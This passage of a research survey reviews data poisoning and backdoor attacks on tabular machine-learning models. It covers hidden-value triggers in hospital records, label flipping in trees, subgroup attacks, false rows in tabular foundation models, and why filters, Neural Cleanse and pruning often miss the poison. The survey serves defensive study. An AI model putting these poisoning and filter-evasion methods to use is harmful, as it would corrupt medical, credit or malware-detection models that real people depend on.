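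One of their four real datasets was a table of diabetes patients. The attacker hid some patients' sex, and the analyst discarded every incomplete row. Sex had been a highly significant predictor, but the attack made it insignificant. It was still insignificant when the analyst instead filled the gaps with MICE, a popular statistical method. Hiding the same share of values at random did not have this effect on any of the datasets.

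This attacker knows a lot: the full dataset, the type of model and how the analyst will handle missing values. But digitally signing every recorded value wouldn't stop the attack, because the attacker doesn't forge any values. The same group's earlier paper, *Deception by Omission* (2023), also points out that missing data are so common that deliberate gaps can pass for ordinary ones. Neither group has tested whether a pattern of gaps can serve as a backdoor trigger when all the labels stay correct.

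### Other tasks and other hospitals

The two Joe studies cover one hospital and one prediction. They leave out the benchmark's three other tasks, which use data from the same database and predict whether a patient will die within the next 24 hours, how long the stay will last and which of 25 conditions the patient has. *BadCLM* (Lyu, Bi and colleagues, 2024) also used MIMIC-III and the mortality task from the Joe studies, for a backdoor in language models that read clinical notes, with a success rate of about 90%.

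Older studies attacked more datasets but with simpler aims. Mozaffari Kermani, Sur-Kolay and colleagues (2015), in *Systematic Poisoning Attacks on and Defenses for Machine Learning in Healthcare*, added malicious rows to five health datasets and tested six learning algorithms. Their attacks either made one diagnosis more likely or caused errors of any kind. An attacker could use summary statistics in place of the training data, or in some cases no data at all, though the attack was then weaker. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, included a health dataset in their attacks on regression models, which predict numbers instead of classes.

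Other researchers have corrupted the labels. Shanthini and colleagues, whose work *Defending the Defender* (2023) summarises, found that wrong labels did more harm than altered features on three medical datasets. However, individual results can be weak evidence. In *Adversarial Examples on XAI-Enabled DT for Smart Healthcare Systems* (2024), a logistic regression found 60% of positive patients before label flipping and 52% after. But the number of positive patients in the test set also rose from 173 to 190, so the two figures come from different test labels, and the fall may not be due to poisoning alone.

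Researchers have studied diagnosis codes and insurance claims far less. The closest work is *SurvAttack* (2024), which alters diagnosis and drug codes to attack models that predict acute kidney injury. It changes records only at test time, so it is an evasion attack, not a poisoning attack. The records cover more than 77,000 patients at another medical centre, which shows that researchers can obtain suitable data from outside MIMIC.

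Recent work has moved towards models that several hospitals train together by federated learning. Alruwaili and Moulahi (2026), in *A robust and verifiable federated learning framework for preventing data poisonous threats*, tested a defence against five kinds of poisoning on tabular breast cancer data. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, looked more closely at the damage one malicious hospital can do. One of Malkani's datasets is a table of heart disease patients from four hospitals. Its training set has 486 patients, 41% from Cleveland and 35% from Hungary.

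When a hospital turns malicious, the shared model also loses that hospital's honest data. Malkani measured this loss by training the model without the hospital, and counted only the remaining damage as the effect of the attack. The table shows the loss of accuracy in percentage points for three ways of combining the hospitals' changes to the model:

| Malicious hospital | How the server combines changes | Loss from missing honest data | Further loss from the attack |
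|---|---|---|---|
| Cleveland | Average weighted by number of patients | 1.9 | 15.7 |
| Cleveland | Equal average | 8.2 | 7.2 |
| Cleveland | Median | 19.1 | None (0.3 gain) |
| Hungary | Average weighted by number of patients | 1.9 | 12.6 |
| Hungary | Equal average | 12.8 | 3.0 |
| Hungary | Median | 17.6 | 1.6 |

The total loss is between 14 and 20 points in every row. Using the median blocked nearly all of the attack, but the model was no more accurate, because there were so few hospitals that losing a large one also reduced accuracy substantially.

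These figures average several attacks, of which only label flipping poisons the data. In the others, the malicious hospital tampers directly with the changes it sends to the server. None of the attacks plants a backdoor, so the experiment measures general damage and doesn't show whether one hospital could make the shared model respond to a trigger.

### Who could do this, and why?

A backdoor attacker needs access to the training records and then to a later patient's record. Other kinds of poisoning require access only to the training records.

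| Attack | What the attacker changes in the training data | What the attacker changes in a later patient's record |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in the measurements | Measured values and labels | Measured values |
| Backdoor in the missing values | Which values are present, and labels | Which values are present, over 48 hours |
| Hiding values to mislead an analyst | Which values are present | Nothing |
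| Wrong labels or malicious rows | Labels or whole rows | Nothing |

Joe and colleagues suggest that an attacker could gain the first kind of access by publishing a poisoned dataset or by running a cloud service on which others train their models. Either would be difficult with a well-known dataset such as MIMIC-III, because developers can get it from its official source. When a hospital trains on its own records, the attacker could instead be someone whose ordinary job allows them to alter the data. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) lists documentation staff, data analysts and research coordinators among such people.

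The second kind of access is harder to explain. To apply the missingness trigger, an attacker has to make a new patient's record match the mask for all 48 hours. If two masks each had 43% of their cells measured but were otherwise unrelated, they would differ in about 400 of the 816 cells. Intensive-care masks resemble one another, so the real number should be lower, but the attacker would still have to edit many cells. Joe and colleagues don't report how closely a record has to match the mask for the backdoor to work.

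Someone who can edit a live record this freely could also enter healthier blood pressures without poisoning the model. But with a backdoor, the attacker doesn't need to work out new values for each patient, and a doctor is less likely to question a missing reading than a false one. Software between the record system and the model could also apply the trigger automatically, leaving the record that doctors see unchanged. However, an attacker who controlled that software could probably change the prediction directly.

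The motives researchers propose are mostly speculative. For mortality prediction, Joe and colleagues mention delaying the care of emergency patients, which would be sabotage or an attack on a particular person. Abtahi and colleagues add financial motives, suggesting that an insurer might want to bias triage to reduce payouts, a drug company to influence prescriptions, and a competitor to discredit a rival hospital. Attackers with these aims would do better to target models that approve claims or recommend drugs than one that predicts death in intensive care, but the backdoor experiments on patient tables have not included models for approving claims or recommending drugs.

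Abtahi and colleagues also argue that 100 to 500 poisoned examples are enough to poison a model, however large its training set. Their evidence comes mostly from laboratory benchmarks of language models, image models and systems that learn by trial and error, not from tables of patient records. Joe and colleagues' missingness attack is consistent with the claim, since it needed fewer than 85 patients on one model. But they did not vary the size of the training set, so their result doesn't show whether the same number would work in a much larger one.

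In one of Abtahi's scenarios, an attacker poisons the training data without editing any records, by paying 200 to 500 people to visit clinics over 12 to 18 months and describe their symptoms from a script. They might, for example, dismiss signs of heart disease as stress. Software transcribes the visits, and the hospital later trains on the transcripts. Real patients also say the trigger, so the attacker doesn't have to alter a later patient's record. Abtahi and coauthors estimate the payments at $20,000 to $200,000, but they give the scenario their lowest confidence rating and know of no precedent. The attack would not work against the mortality models in the Joe experiments, because the recruits would have to spend 48 hours in intensive care.

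## How do different models respond to flipped labels and poisoned rows?

The more easily a model can fit a small region of the table separately from the rest, the less poison an attacker needs to change its predictions there. Decision trees and large neural networks can do this easily, while linear models mostly can't. In a November 2026 experiment, a single false row reversed 98.7% of a random forest's correct predictions about the targeted rows, but only 1.8% of a logistic regression's.

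### How a tree makes room for poisoned rows

In the lender's backdoor, the planted applicants live with family, have exactly seven open loans and are labelled "repaid". Suppose there are 40 of them, and only three genuine borrowers also live with family and have seven loans. A decision tree can separate these 43 rows from all the others by testing whether the applicant lives with family, has more than six loans, and has more than seven. The tests lead to a leaf, an end point where the tree predicts the most common outcome among the training rows that reach it. This leaf predicts "repaid", whatever the three genuine borrowers did.

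A minimum leaf size weakens the attack. If every leaf must hold at least 100 rows, a leaf containing the 40 planted rows must also contain at least 60 genuine borrowers. If nearly all of those borrowers defaulted, the leaf predicts "defaulted". Averaging over many trees can help too. A random forest gives each tree a random sample of the rows and features, so some trees never use the housing column and classify the applicant by other features. Gradient boosting adds many small corrections, so no single tree does much to change the prediction, but new trees keep correcting for the planted rows as long as the model gets them wrong.

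The training procedure doesn't look for the trigger directly. At each node, it picks the test that best separates the classes, often by measuring entropy:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

where p is the share of rows at the node that belong to one class. H is 0 if all the rows have the same label and 1 if the classes are equally common. The information gain of a test is the node's entropy minus the average entropy of the two groups it creates, weighted by their size.

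Flipping one label can change the gain a lot in a small node. Suppose a node holds 11 borrowers, and the best test puts four who repaid and one who defaulted on the left, and two who repaid and four who defaulted on the right. The gain is 0.16. If the attacker relabels one of the four repayers on the left as a defaulter, the gain falls to 0.05, and another test may now have a higher gain. In a node with 11,000 borrowers in the same proportions, one flip changes the gain by less than 0.0002. An attacker who controls few rows can therefore rarely change the tests near the top of a tree, where nodes hold many rows, but can often change those near the bottom.

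### Flipping labels in trees and forests

Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori (2024), in *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees*, use this difference to speed up an attack on a model's overall accuracy. The obvious method is to flip each label in turn, retrain the tree, keep the most damaging flip and start again. With 5,000 rows and 500 flips, that means training up to 2.5 million trees. Timber first works out which labels could change the best test at each node. When it tries a flip, it retrains only the part of the tree below the first node that could change. It gives the same result as the obvious method, but took about three hours instead of seven on a spam dataset. A faster version tries the flips that need the least retraining first and accepts the first one that does any damage.

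The attacks targeted random forests of 2 to 15 trees, and the attacker knew the training data and the model's settings. The table shows the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged rows that are actually positive with the share of positive rows that the model flags. A perfect model scores 1.

| Dataset | No flips | Timber, 10% of labels flipped | Faster version, 10% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
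| Musk2 (molecules) | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Wine | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Spambase (emails) | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Breast-Cancer | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.83 |

These losses are large, but the 10% figure understates the poisoning because the attacker flipped labels only in the positive class. If a fifth of the rows were positive, for example, flipping 10% of all rows would relabel half of the positive ones. The forests were also small, and every tree trained on all the rows, so they lacked some of the protection that forests usually get from sampling rows.

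Label flips do much more damage when the attacker chooses the labels carefully. Calzavara and colleagues left random flips out of their comparison because the flips did so little damage at these rates. According to their summary, *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning* (2022) found that random flips harmed forests, but at rates of 10% to 30%. The faster version of Timber lowered the Musk2 score to 0.34, while a general-purpose method that ignores how trees work lowered it only to 0.49.

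Timber doesn't extend easily to boosted trees. In a random forest, the attacker can retrain part of one tree without changing the others. In boosting, each tree is trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones, so a change to one tree alters all the trees that follow.

Calzavara and colleagues' experiment also did not test whether discrete columns make trees harder to disturb. A tree can split on a yes/no flag in only one way, but it can split on an income column with thousands of different values in thousands of ways. A node that can split only on flags has fewer tests that score almost as well as its best one, so a single flipped label should be less likely to change which test it picks.

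### Weights and hidden units

A linear model can only represent a trigger as a sum of weights. Suppose a malware detector gives a typical malicious program a score of +3 and calls anything above 0 malicious. To learn that flags A and B together mean "harmless", it could give each flag a weight of −2, so a malicious program with both flags scores −1. But a malicious program with only flag A now scores +1, much closer to the threshold. Genuine malicious programs with only one of the flags counteract this change during training, so rare flags make better triggers here too.

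A linear model cannot learn some triggers. The number of open loans has a single weight, so each extra loan moves the score by the same amount in the same direction. The model can learn that very high counts mean "repaid", but not that exactly seven loans do. If the lender one-hot encodes the counts, "seven loans" gets its own column and weight, and the model can easily learn the trigger.

A neural network can represent the combination of A and B directly. A hidden unit that computes max(0, A + B − 1) outputs 1 when both flags are on and 0 otherwise. A weight of −4 on that unit subtracts 4 from the scores of only the programs with both flags. Whether training produces such a unit depends on how much error the unit removes. That depends on the number of poisoned rows, how hard they are to fit in other ways, and the size of the trigger. In Severi's EMBER experiments, the attack usually needed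 a larger trigger against the neural network than against LightGBM.

The network's size also matters. In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) poisoned one cluster of points in an artificial dataset with two features. The boundary of a logistic regression hardly moved, because correctly labelled points in nearby clusters held it in place, but a network with two layers and 300 nodes bent its boundary around the poisoned cluster.

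### Attacks on a subgroup

A subgroup attack makes the model misclassify people in one group while its accuracy on everyone else stays about the same. In tabular data, the attacker can define the group by its categories, such as women who work in clerical jobs. Unlike a backdoor, the attack needs no trigger, so the attacker doesn't have to alter the records the model later classifies.

In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) introduced the attack and tested it on income predictions from the Adult census data. They defined subgroups by education, race and gender, and kept those with 10 to 100 people. The attacker takes records of people in the subgroup from a separate sample of similar data, gives them the wrong label and adds them to the training set. The attacked model was a neural network with one hidden layer of 10 units.

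Accuracy on Black women who had finished high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7% when the attacker added twice as many poisoned rows as the subgroup had genuine ones. Across the five worst-affected subgroups, accuracy fell by an average of 19.5 percentage points. The attack did more damage when an algorithm grouped similar people into clusters than when the categories were chosen by hand. Accuracy on the five worst-affected clusters fell by an average of 36.7 points, with about 45 poisoned rows each. In a comparable test with as many poisoned rows as genuine ones, accuracy on people outside the attacked clusters fell by an average of 1.4 points.

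These figures describe the worst cases, which Jagielski and colleagues picked out after the attack. The groups are so small that a few test cases can change the result considerably. Accuracy on the single worst-affected subgroup fell by 46.7 points when the attacker added as many rows as there were genuine ones, but by only 25 points when the attacker added twice as many. Jagielski and colleagues attribute such reversals to the unpredictable way neural networks train, but chance in small samples may also contribute.

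They also proved that there is no purely algorithmic defence against the attack for models that decide each subgroup's prediction from that subgroup's labels alone. Such a model has to predict the subgroup's most common label, so an attacker who supplies most of the labels controls the prediction. If a table of 10,000 rows consists of 100 subgroups, about 100 false rows are enough to attack the smallest one. Real models only partly behave this way. In the experiments, no subgroup dropped to zero accuracy, even with two false rows for every genuine one.

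Linear models are among the least local, because every row helps to set the same few weights. In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) measured how much this protects different groups. They attacked a linear support vector machine trained on 15,682 people from the Adult data, and defined subgroups by up to three categories. The goal was to make the model misclassify at least half of the low earners in a subgroup. Of 4,338 subgroups, 1,602 needed no poison because the clean model already made that many errors. For each of the other 2,736, they looked for the smallest number of added rows needed to reach that error rate.

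The number of rows the attacker had to add varied widely, even between groups that differed in one category. For women in clerical jobs whom the census listed as "unmarried", it was roughly 310 rows, or about 2% of the training set. For those listed as "not in family", it was about 1,100 rows, or 7%. The two groups were of similar size, and the clean model classified both perfectly.

The best predictor of how hard a subgroup was to attack was how much worse a model had to fit the rest of the data to misclassify it. Rose and colleagues searched for a model that misclassified the subgroup but fitted the whole training set as well as possible, and compared its loss with the clean model's. If the difference was small, misclassifying the subgroup conflicted with few other rows, and the attack needed little poison. The subgroup's size and the model's accuracy on it did not reliably predict the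 difficulty. Among subgroups of similar size that the clean model classified perfectly, low earners were also easier to attack when more people with the same categories had high incomes, but this explained only part of the variation.

On discrete data, an attacker may gain little from using a more sophisticated method than label flipping. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020) compared an optimised attack with label flipping on the same census data. With equal numbers of poisoned rows, the optimised attack cut a linear model's accuracy on one cluster of people to 0%, and label flipping cut it to 2.8%. The paper attributes the small difference partly to the data, because 53 of the 57 columns are yes/no values with constraints between them. An attacker therefore has few values to choose from beyond those that real people already have. Label flipping was less effective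 against larger clusters, presumably because they overlap more with the rest of the population.

Gupta and colleagues compared models of different sizes on the Adult data, from logistic regression to larger neural networks. They flipped either half or two thirds of the labels in a subgroup. The largest model's loss of accuracy on the attacked subgroups was 82% larger than the smallest model's when half the labels were flipped, and 89% larger when two thirds were. On photographs of faces, model size made no difference at the lower rate and a difference of only 22% at the higher one.

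The census subgroups were also easier to attack than subgroups of the same relative size in the other datasets. For a subgroup that made up 3% of the training set, accuracy fell by up to 80 points on the census data, 35 on internet comments and 25 on faces. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this is because the census table has explicit columns for the categories that define a subgroup, whereas an image model has to infer age or hair colour from pixels. Their experiment can't confirm this, because the datasets also differ in size, task and the type of model trained on them. In the stronger attack, two thirds of the subgroup's labels were false, so a large network that misclassified the subgroup was fitting its training data accurately.

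### Models that read the table when they predict

Developers train a tabular foundation model in advance, mostly on large numbers of artificial tables. The lender then gives the model a set of labelled rows, called the context, along with a new applicant, and the model predicts the applicant's label in one pass, without training on the lender's data. The best-known examples are TabPFN and TabICL. An attacker poisons such a model by altering the context, and the poison takes effect at the next prediction, with no retraining.

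In *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, Alparslan (2026) tested the simplest version of this attack. The attacker knows the row whose prediction they want to change, such as their own loan application, and can edit the rows that the model uses as context. They replace between one and five random rows with exact copies of the target row, each with the wrong label. The tests covered 30 public two-class datasets, with up to 50 target rows per dataset and contexts of up to 2,400 rows. The table shows the average share of correct predictions that the copies reversed.

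| False copies in the context | TabICL | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 65% |
| 2 | 79% | 90% |
| 3 | 94% | 97% |
| 5 | 99% | 99% |

As a control, Alparslan added the same copies with the true label. They reversed only one correct prediction across all the datasets, models and numbers of copies, so the false label caused the attack's reversals, not the duplication. Adding a single true copy also corrected about 80% of the predictions that had been wrong without it. The attack changed the average AUC on the other rows by no more than 0.001.

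### How one row changes the prediction

The false copy works differently in the two models. TabPFN's last step is a weighted vote. For each new row, the model assigns a weight to every row in the context, with the weights adding up to 100%, and predicts the label with more than half of the total. In predictions that one exact copy reversed, the copy received only 31% of the weight on average, while the genuine rows of the wrong class received 45%, about four times as much as before the attack. The false row therefore changed the prediction mostly by increasing the weight of genuine rows that shared its label. With three copies, the copies received 72% of the weight and were usually enough to change the prediction on their own.

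TabICL turns each row into an embedding, which is a long list of numbers, and a small neural network predicts the label from the new row's embedding. An earlier study found that the model usually predicts the class whose average embedding points in the most similar direction. A single false copy changes the target row's embedding but hardly changes these averages, because it is one row among hundreds or thousands. When one copy reversed a prediction, the target's embedding turned by the equivalent of about 39 degrees towards the wrong class. Before the attack, about one of the 25 genuine rows nearest to the target had the wrong label, and afterwards about 21 did.

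Alparslan measured what changes inside the models but did not intervene in their calculations, so the measurements don't prove that these changes cause the reversals.

### The same rows in trained models

Ordinary models can also follow a false copy, as foundation models do. Alparslan trained three of them on the same poisoned tables with default settings. One false copy reversed 98.7% of correct predictions in a random forest, 52% in CatBoost (a gradient-boosting program), and 1.8% in a logistic regression.

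The way forests sample their data probably explains the first figure. For each tree, a standard random forest draws as many rows as the table contains, with replacement, so any given row appears in about 63% of the samples. A fully grown tree keeps splitting until each leaf contains only one class. If the false copy is in a tree's sample and no genuine duplicate is, the target row ends up in the same leaf as the copy and gets its label. About 63% of the trees then vote for the wrong class, so the forest predicts it. Averaging over trees doesn't protect against a row that appears in most of the samples, but a minimum leaf size would let neighbouring rows outvote it.

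CatBoost's default trees have at most 64 leaves, so a false row usually shares its leaf with dozens of genuine ones, and the model needs many rounds of correction to fit it. The logistic regression can fit the false row only by moving a boundary that also depends on all the other rows. This made it resistant, but it was also the least accurate of the five models, with an average AUC of 0.885 compared with about 0.96 for the foundation models.

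One copy had almost the same average success rate against CatBoost and TabICL, but it succeeded on different datasets. On a table of pulsar observations, one copy reversed more than half of CatBoost's correct predictions and none of those made by the two foundation models, TabICL and TabPFN. On a table of speech sounds, it reversed 98% for the foundation models and at most a quarter for CatBoost.

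### Where a false row lies

Scattered errors do much less harm than errors aimed at one row. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) found that TabPFN's performance on synthetic tables stayed high as the share of wrong labels increased. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) relabelled malicious network traffic as harmless in contexts of 2,000 rows. On one of their two datasets, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL were both still more than 99% accurate with 10% of labels flipped. At 20%, TabPFN-2.5 was 98.9% accurate, but TabICL fell to 88.2%, with large differences between runs.

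A backdoor needed far fewer rows. Nassiri and colleagues put a trigger into 10 of the 2,000 rows and labelled them harmless. Malicious traffic with the same trigger then passed as harmless 96% of the time with TabPFN-2.5 and 99.7% with TabICL. The trigger was extreme, setting the chosen features to 10 standard deviations above their average. It had a 0% success rate against XGBoost, but the researchers trained that model on clean data, so the result doesn't show that boosted trees resist poisoning.

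In another test, the attacker couldn't change any rows or labels and could only choose which genuine rows entered the context. The attacker filled up to 20% of the context with correctly labelled rows that lay unusually close to the opposite class. Accuracy hardly changed, even on the test rows nearest to the other class. Other ways of choosing rows might work better, and both datasets were easy enough that the models made very few errors.

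### The missing test on categories

None of these experiments tests how a foundation model responds to poisoned categorical values. Alparslan used 30 datasets that contain only numbers, so that differences in how the models handle categories would not affect the comparison. Nassiri and colleagues also kept only numerical columns.

The difference could matter because exact duplicates are rare among measurements and common among categories. Only 17 of Alparslan's 1,480 target rows had a genuine duplicate in the context, and a single false copy did not reverse the prediction for any of those 17. Five copies succeeded only against rows with three duplicates or fewer. Suppose the lender's table recorded only housing type (three options), whether the borrower had missed a payment, and a loan count from 0 to 5. These allow 36 combinations, so in a table of 2,400 borrowers, each combination would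 have about 67 rows on average. One false copy of a common combination would probably have little effect. A borrower with a rare combination would not have this protection, and adding a precise monthly income to the table would make nearly every row unique again.

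## Which defences work on discrete data?

Filters for unusual rows can remove nearly all of a backdoor built from rare values, but usually miss one built from common values. Repairing a model after training has worked against some backdoors but hardly affected others. A few defences have mathematical guarantees, but in tests on tabular data these typically covered changes to only three or four features.

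### Filtering the training data

A filter tries to find the poisoned rows and delete them before training. Severi and colleagues tried three filters against their malware backdoors.

Each tree in an Isolation Forest picks a random column and a random cut-off, splits the rows there, and repeats. The method treats rows that end up alone after few splits as unusual. By default, each tree uses a sample of only 256 rows. If 2% of the harmless files carry a trigger, a sample contains about five triggered files, so they look rare even when the full table has thousands.

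HDBSCAN groups rows that lie close together. Severi's group expected the poisoned files to cluster tightly because they share the trigger's values. The filter then deletes each row with a probability that depends on how well it fits its own cluster compared with the nearest other one.

Spectral Signatures finds the direction in which the rows vary most, scores each row by how far it lies along that direction, and deletes the rows with the highest scores. If many rows share a strong pattern, the direction should shift towards them. Severi et al. deleted the highest-scoring 15% of rows.

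There were 6,000 poisoned files and about 300,000 genuine harmless ones. The triggers used the 17 features that an attacker can set in a working Windows program. The filters examined only the 32 most important features, on the assumption that the attacker would use such features. Each cell gives the number of poisoned files removed, then the number of harmless files lost.

| Victim and trigger | HDBSCAN | Spectral Signatures | Isolation Forest |
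|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, MinPopulation | 3,825 / 102,251 | 962 / 45,000 | 6,000 / 11,184 |
| LightGBM, CountAbsSHAP | 3,372 / 93,430 | 961 / 44,999 | 6,000 / 11,480 |
| LightGBM, greedy (Combined) | 1,607 / 115,282 | 328 / 45,000 | 204 / 8,927 |
| Neural network, MinPopulation | 3,075 / 137,597 | 906 / 45,000 | 6,000 / 14,512 |
| Neural network, CountAbsSHAP | 2,499 / 125,460 | 906 / 45,000 | 6,000 / 15,362 |
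| Neural network, greedy (Combined) | 1,610 / 120,401 | 904 / 45,000 | 175 / 13,289 |

A useful filter has to remove a larger share of the poisoned files than of the genuine ones, since deleting files at random would remove equal shares of both. Spectral Signatures did not clearly do better than random deletion, removing 15% of the genuine files and at most 16% of the poisoned ones. HDBSCAN clearly did better only for the first two attacks on LightGBM, where it removed 56% to 64% of the poisoned files but also about a third of the genuine ones.

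Isolation Forest removed all the poison from four of the six attacks and lost only 4% to 5% of the genuine files. LightGBM then recognised 99% of malware with the trigger, up from less than 60%. But Isolation Forest detected the greedy trigger no better than chance. That did little harm in this experiment because LightGBM already recognised 83% of malware with that trigger. The failure matters more when the attacker plants the trigger in malware-like files. In tests by Utomo and colleagues, this made the greedy attack much stronger but hardly any easier to detect.

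The recognition rates after filtering should be read with some caution, because differences between training runs may explain part of the changes. Spectral Signatures removed only 15% of the greedy poison from the neural network's training data, yet recognition rose from 85% to 97%. HDBSCAN removed half of the MinPopulation poison, but recognition fell from 41% to 35%.

### Choosing the right columns

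Isolation Forest found only about 1% of the poisoned Windows files when it was run on all 2,351 features. It was also run on the full feature lists for Android apps and PDFs, where it found none of the poisoned apps and 12.5% of the poisoned PDFs.

Much of this happens because each tree chooses the features it cuts on at random. With 2,351 features to choose from, a tree picks one of the trigger's 17 about once in 138 cuts, and a tree of the default size is only about eight cuts deep. If the filter examines 32 features and eight of them belong to the trigger, a quarter of the cuts fall on a trigger feature. The PDF result fits this explanation, because that trigger covered 30 of only 135 features.

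The defender therefore has to guess which columns the attacker used. Checking the most important columns works well against Severi's triggers, which the attacker built from important features. Tian's variation-ratio triggers use features that hardly vary, some of which may not be among the 32.

Feature scaling may also affect detection. Utomo's group put the features on a common scale before filtering, and Spectral Signatures then detected most of the files poisoned with rare values. On unscaled data, the direction of greatest variation mostly follows whichever column has the largest numbers.

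### Poison that looks ordinary

*CatBack* pulls each poisoned row towards the table's most common values, so searching for unusual rows is a poor way to find them. Tajalli and colleagues ran Isolation Forest on two tables with 2% poison, setting it to flag as many rows as were poisoned. It flagged 520 rows of the Adult census data and 9,296 rows of the forest data, and none were poisoned. Picking the same number of rows at random would have found about 10 poisoned rows in the census data and 186 in the forest data.

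DBSCAN, a simpler relative of HDBSCAN that uses one fixed distance to decide which rows are neighbours, flagged 56% of the genuine rows in the census data but only 18% of the poisoned ones. On the forest data, it flagged 14% of the genuine rows and 23% of the poisoned ones. This is slightly better than chance, but deleting the flagged rows would remove 63,000 genuine rows along with 2,100 poisoned ones.

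### Looking inside the network

Pleiter and colleagues got much better results from Spectral Signatures when they applied it to a neural network's internal values, as its inventors intended. They trained TabNet on the poisoned table, recorded the 64 numbers that enter its last layer for each training row, and scored the rows on those numbers. A network that has learned a backdoor has to represent the trigger somewhere in its internal values, so poisoned rows may stand out there even if their original features look ordinary.

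In most tests, the poisoned rows had clearly different scores from the clean ones. The exception was the particle data with a trigger made of common values. That trigger already made a clean model predict the target class, so the network had little new to learn.

The attacker then switched from the most common values in the whole table to the most common values among rows of the target class, which made the poisoned rows resemble that class. The filter mostly stopped working. On the forest data, the poisoned rows still formed a separate group, but so did some rows in a class the attacker had not targeted, so a defender could not have told which group to delete.

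*CatBack* got past the same filter in more than three quarters of Tajalli's tests, even though the filter was given the poisoning rate and could delete 1.5 times as many rows as were poisoned. The filter did detect most of the attacks on Bank Marketing, the smallest table. The attacker could make those attacks harder to detect by optimising the trigger only on rows already close to the target class, which need smaller changes.

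The three groups' results on Spectral Signatures are compatible because they come from different conditions. The filter failed on Severi's raw features, worked on the internal values of Pleiter's networks, and failed when the attacker made the poisoned rows resemble ordinary ones.

### Why Neural Cleanse fails with two classes

Neural Cleanse examines a trained model without its training data. For each class, it searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign almost any input to that class. A backdoor lets a small change move inputs into the attacker's class, so that class should need an unusually small one. The method measures how far the size of each class's change is from the median size, divides that distance by the median distance times a standard correction factor of 1.48, and flags the class if the result exceeds 2.

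With two classes, the result can never exceed 2. Suppose the smallest changes have sizes 1 and 9. The median is 5, and both sizes are 4 away from it, so the median distance is also 4. Both classes score 4/(1.48 × 4), or about 0.7. Sizes of 1 and 1,000 would give the same score.

Tajalli and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on 12 combinations of network and two-class table, each with and without a backdoor. Of the 24 scores, 23 were between 0.66 and 0.69. The test could not have detected any backdoor on the two-class tables, although Tajalli and colleagues count these results as evidence that *CatBack* is stealthy. Only the forest data, with seven classes, provide a real test. The three backdoored networks scored 0.003, 0.005 and 1.5, so the test flagged none of them. One clean network scored 1.9, nearly a false alarm.

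Beatrix, another check on the model, probably has the same problem. It measures how strongly the outputs of a network's internal units vary together and looks for a class in which this pattern is abnormal. It raises an alarm if the logarithm of its final score exceeds 2. For nearly all the two-class models, Tajalli's group obtained −0.394, the logarithm of the constant 0.6745 that two classes produce in Neural Cleanse. On the forest data, the results were −0.39, −0.04 and 0.11, so Beatrix did miss the backdoor there.

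Searching for a trigger is difficult in tabular data, even when there are many classes. Pleiter's group tried every plausible value of each column, plus some slightly beyond its range, to see whether any value pushed most predictions into one class. In the loan data, certain values of a borrower's credit sub-grade sent more than 90% of a clean model's predictions to one class. A search for the smallest trigger would report that column instead of the attacker's two-column trigger. The search worked better when the attacker had used a single unimportant column, because such a column should have little effect on a clean model's predictions.

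### Fine-Pruning

Fine-Pruning removes the parts of a neural network that are least active on clean data, because the backdoor may depend on them. The defender then trains the remaining network on clean rows to recover its accuracy.

Pleiter's group tried pruning on an FT-Transformer trained on the forest data, with a backdoor triggered by one out-of-range number. They had to remove half the units in the pruned layers, which cut the attack's success rate from 99.7% to 1.7% but also cut clean accuracy from 95.4% to 70.2%. Further training on 20,000 clean rows restored accuracy to 92.1%, while the attack's success rate rose only to 4.2%.

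Tajalli's group had less success against *CatBack*. They pruned up to 90% of the units and trained for five more passes through the data. Before pruning, nearly all the attack success rates were above 93%. Each cell shows the attack success rate after pruning and retraining, followed by clean accuracy.

| Dataset | FT-Transformer | SAINT |
|---|---|---|
| Adult Census Income | 25% / 85% | 84% / 88% |
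| Bank Marketing | 23% / 81% | 100% / 87% |
| Card payments | 0.2% / 99.95% | 91% / 99.95% |
| HIGGS | 64% / 77% | 78% / 79% |
| Forest Cover Type | 99% / 79% | 66% / 91% |
| Poker hands | 75% / 68% | 66% / 99.96% |

The defence removed most of the backdoor in only three of the 12 cases. Tajalli and colleagues suggest that a network uses few units to learn a simple two-class task and many more to learn a complicated one, so a backdoor is easier to cut out of a network trained on the simple task.

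The two groups' opposite results for FT-Transformer on the forest data may also come from differences in their procedures. Pleiter's trigger was a single number, whereas *CatBack* can shift every column. Pleiter's group stopped pruning when they saw the backdoor disappear, which a real defender could not do without knowing the trigger. They also kept training until the network recovered, while Tajalli's network was still about 17 points less accurate than before pruning.

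Ordinary retraining can also weaken a backdoor. Tajalli's group changed the distribution of a quarter of the columns, in a quarter of the training rows and all the test rows, then retrained. *CatBack*'s success rate against TabNet fell to 19% on the census data and 24% on the forest data, but it stayed above 91% against SAINT.

### Defences designed for malware detectors

*Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) improves on the earlier filters by checking how a model reacts to each group of suspicious files. The method works with any type of classifier and doesn't need a set of files known to be clean, which is expensive because experts have to examine each file.

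The defence works as follows:

1. The defender picks the most important features (16 for EMBER) with a decision tree.
2. A clustering program groups the harmless-labelled files by those features.
3. The defender assumes that the largest cluster is clean and trains a model on it together with all the malware.
4. The model scores the other clusters. Clusters that it fits well join the training set, 5% of the clusters at a time, and the defender retrains the model after each addition.
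5. The defender deletes the remaining suspicious clusters, or "patches" them by replacing their important features with values drawn at random from the accepted files.

A model that hasn't seen the trigger should fit a cluster of poisoned files badly, because it hasn't learned to classify those files as harmless. One version of the method also looks for clusters that the model fits much better after training on them.

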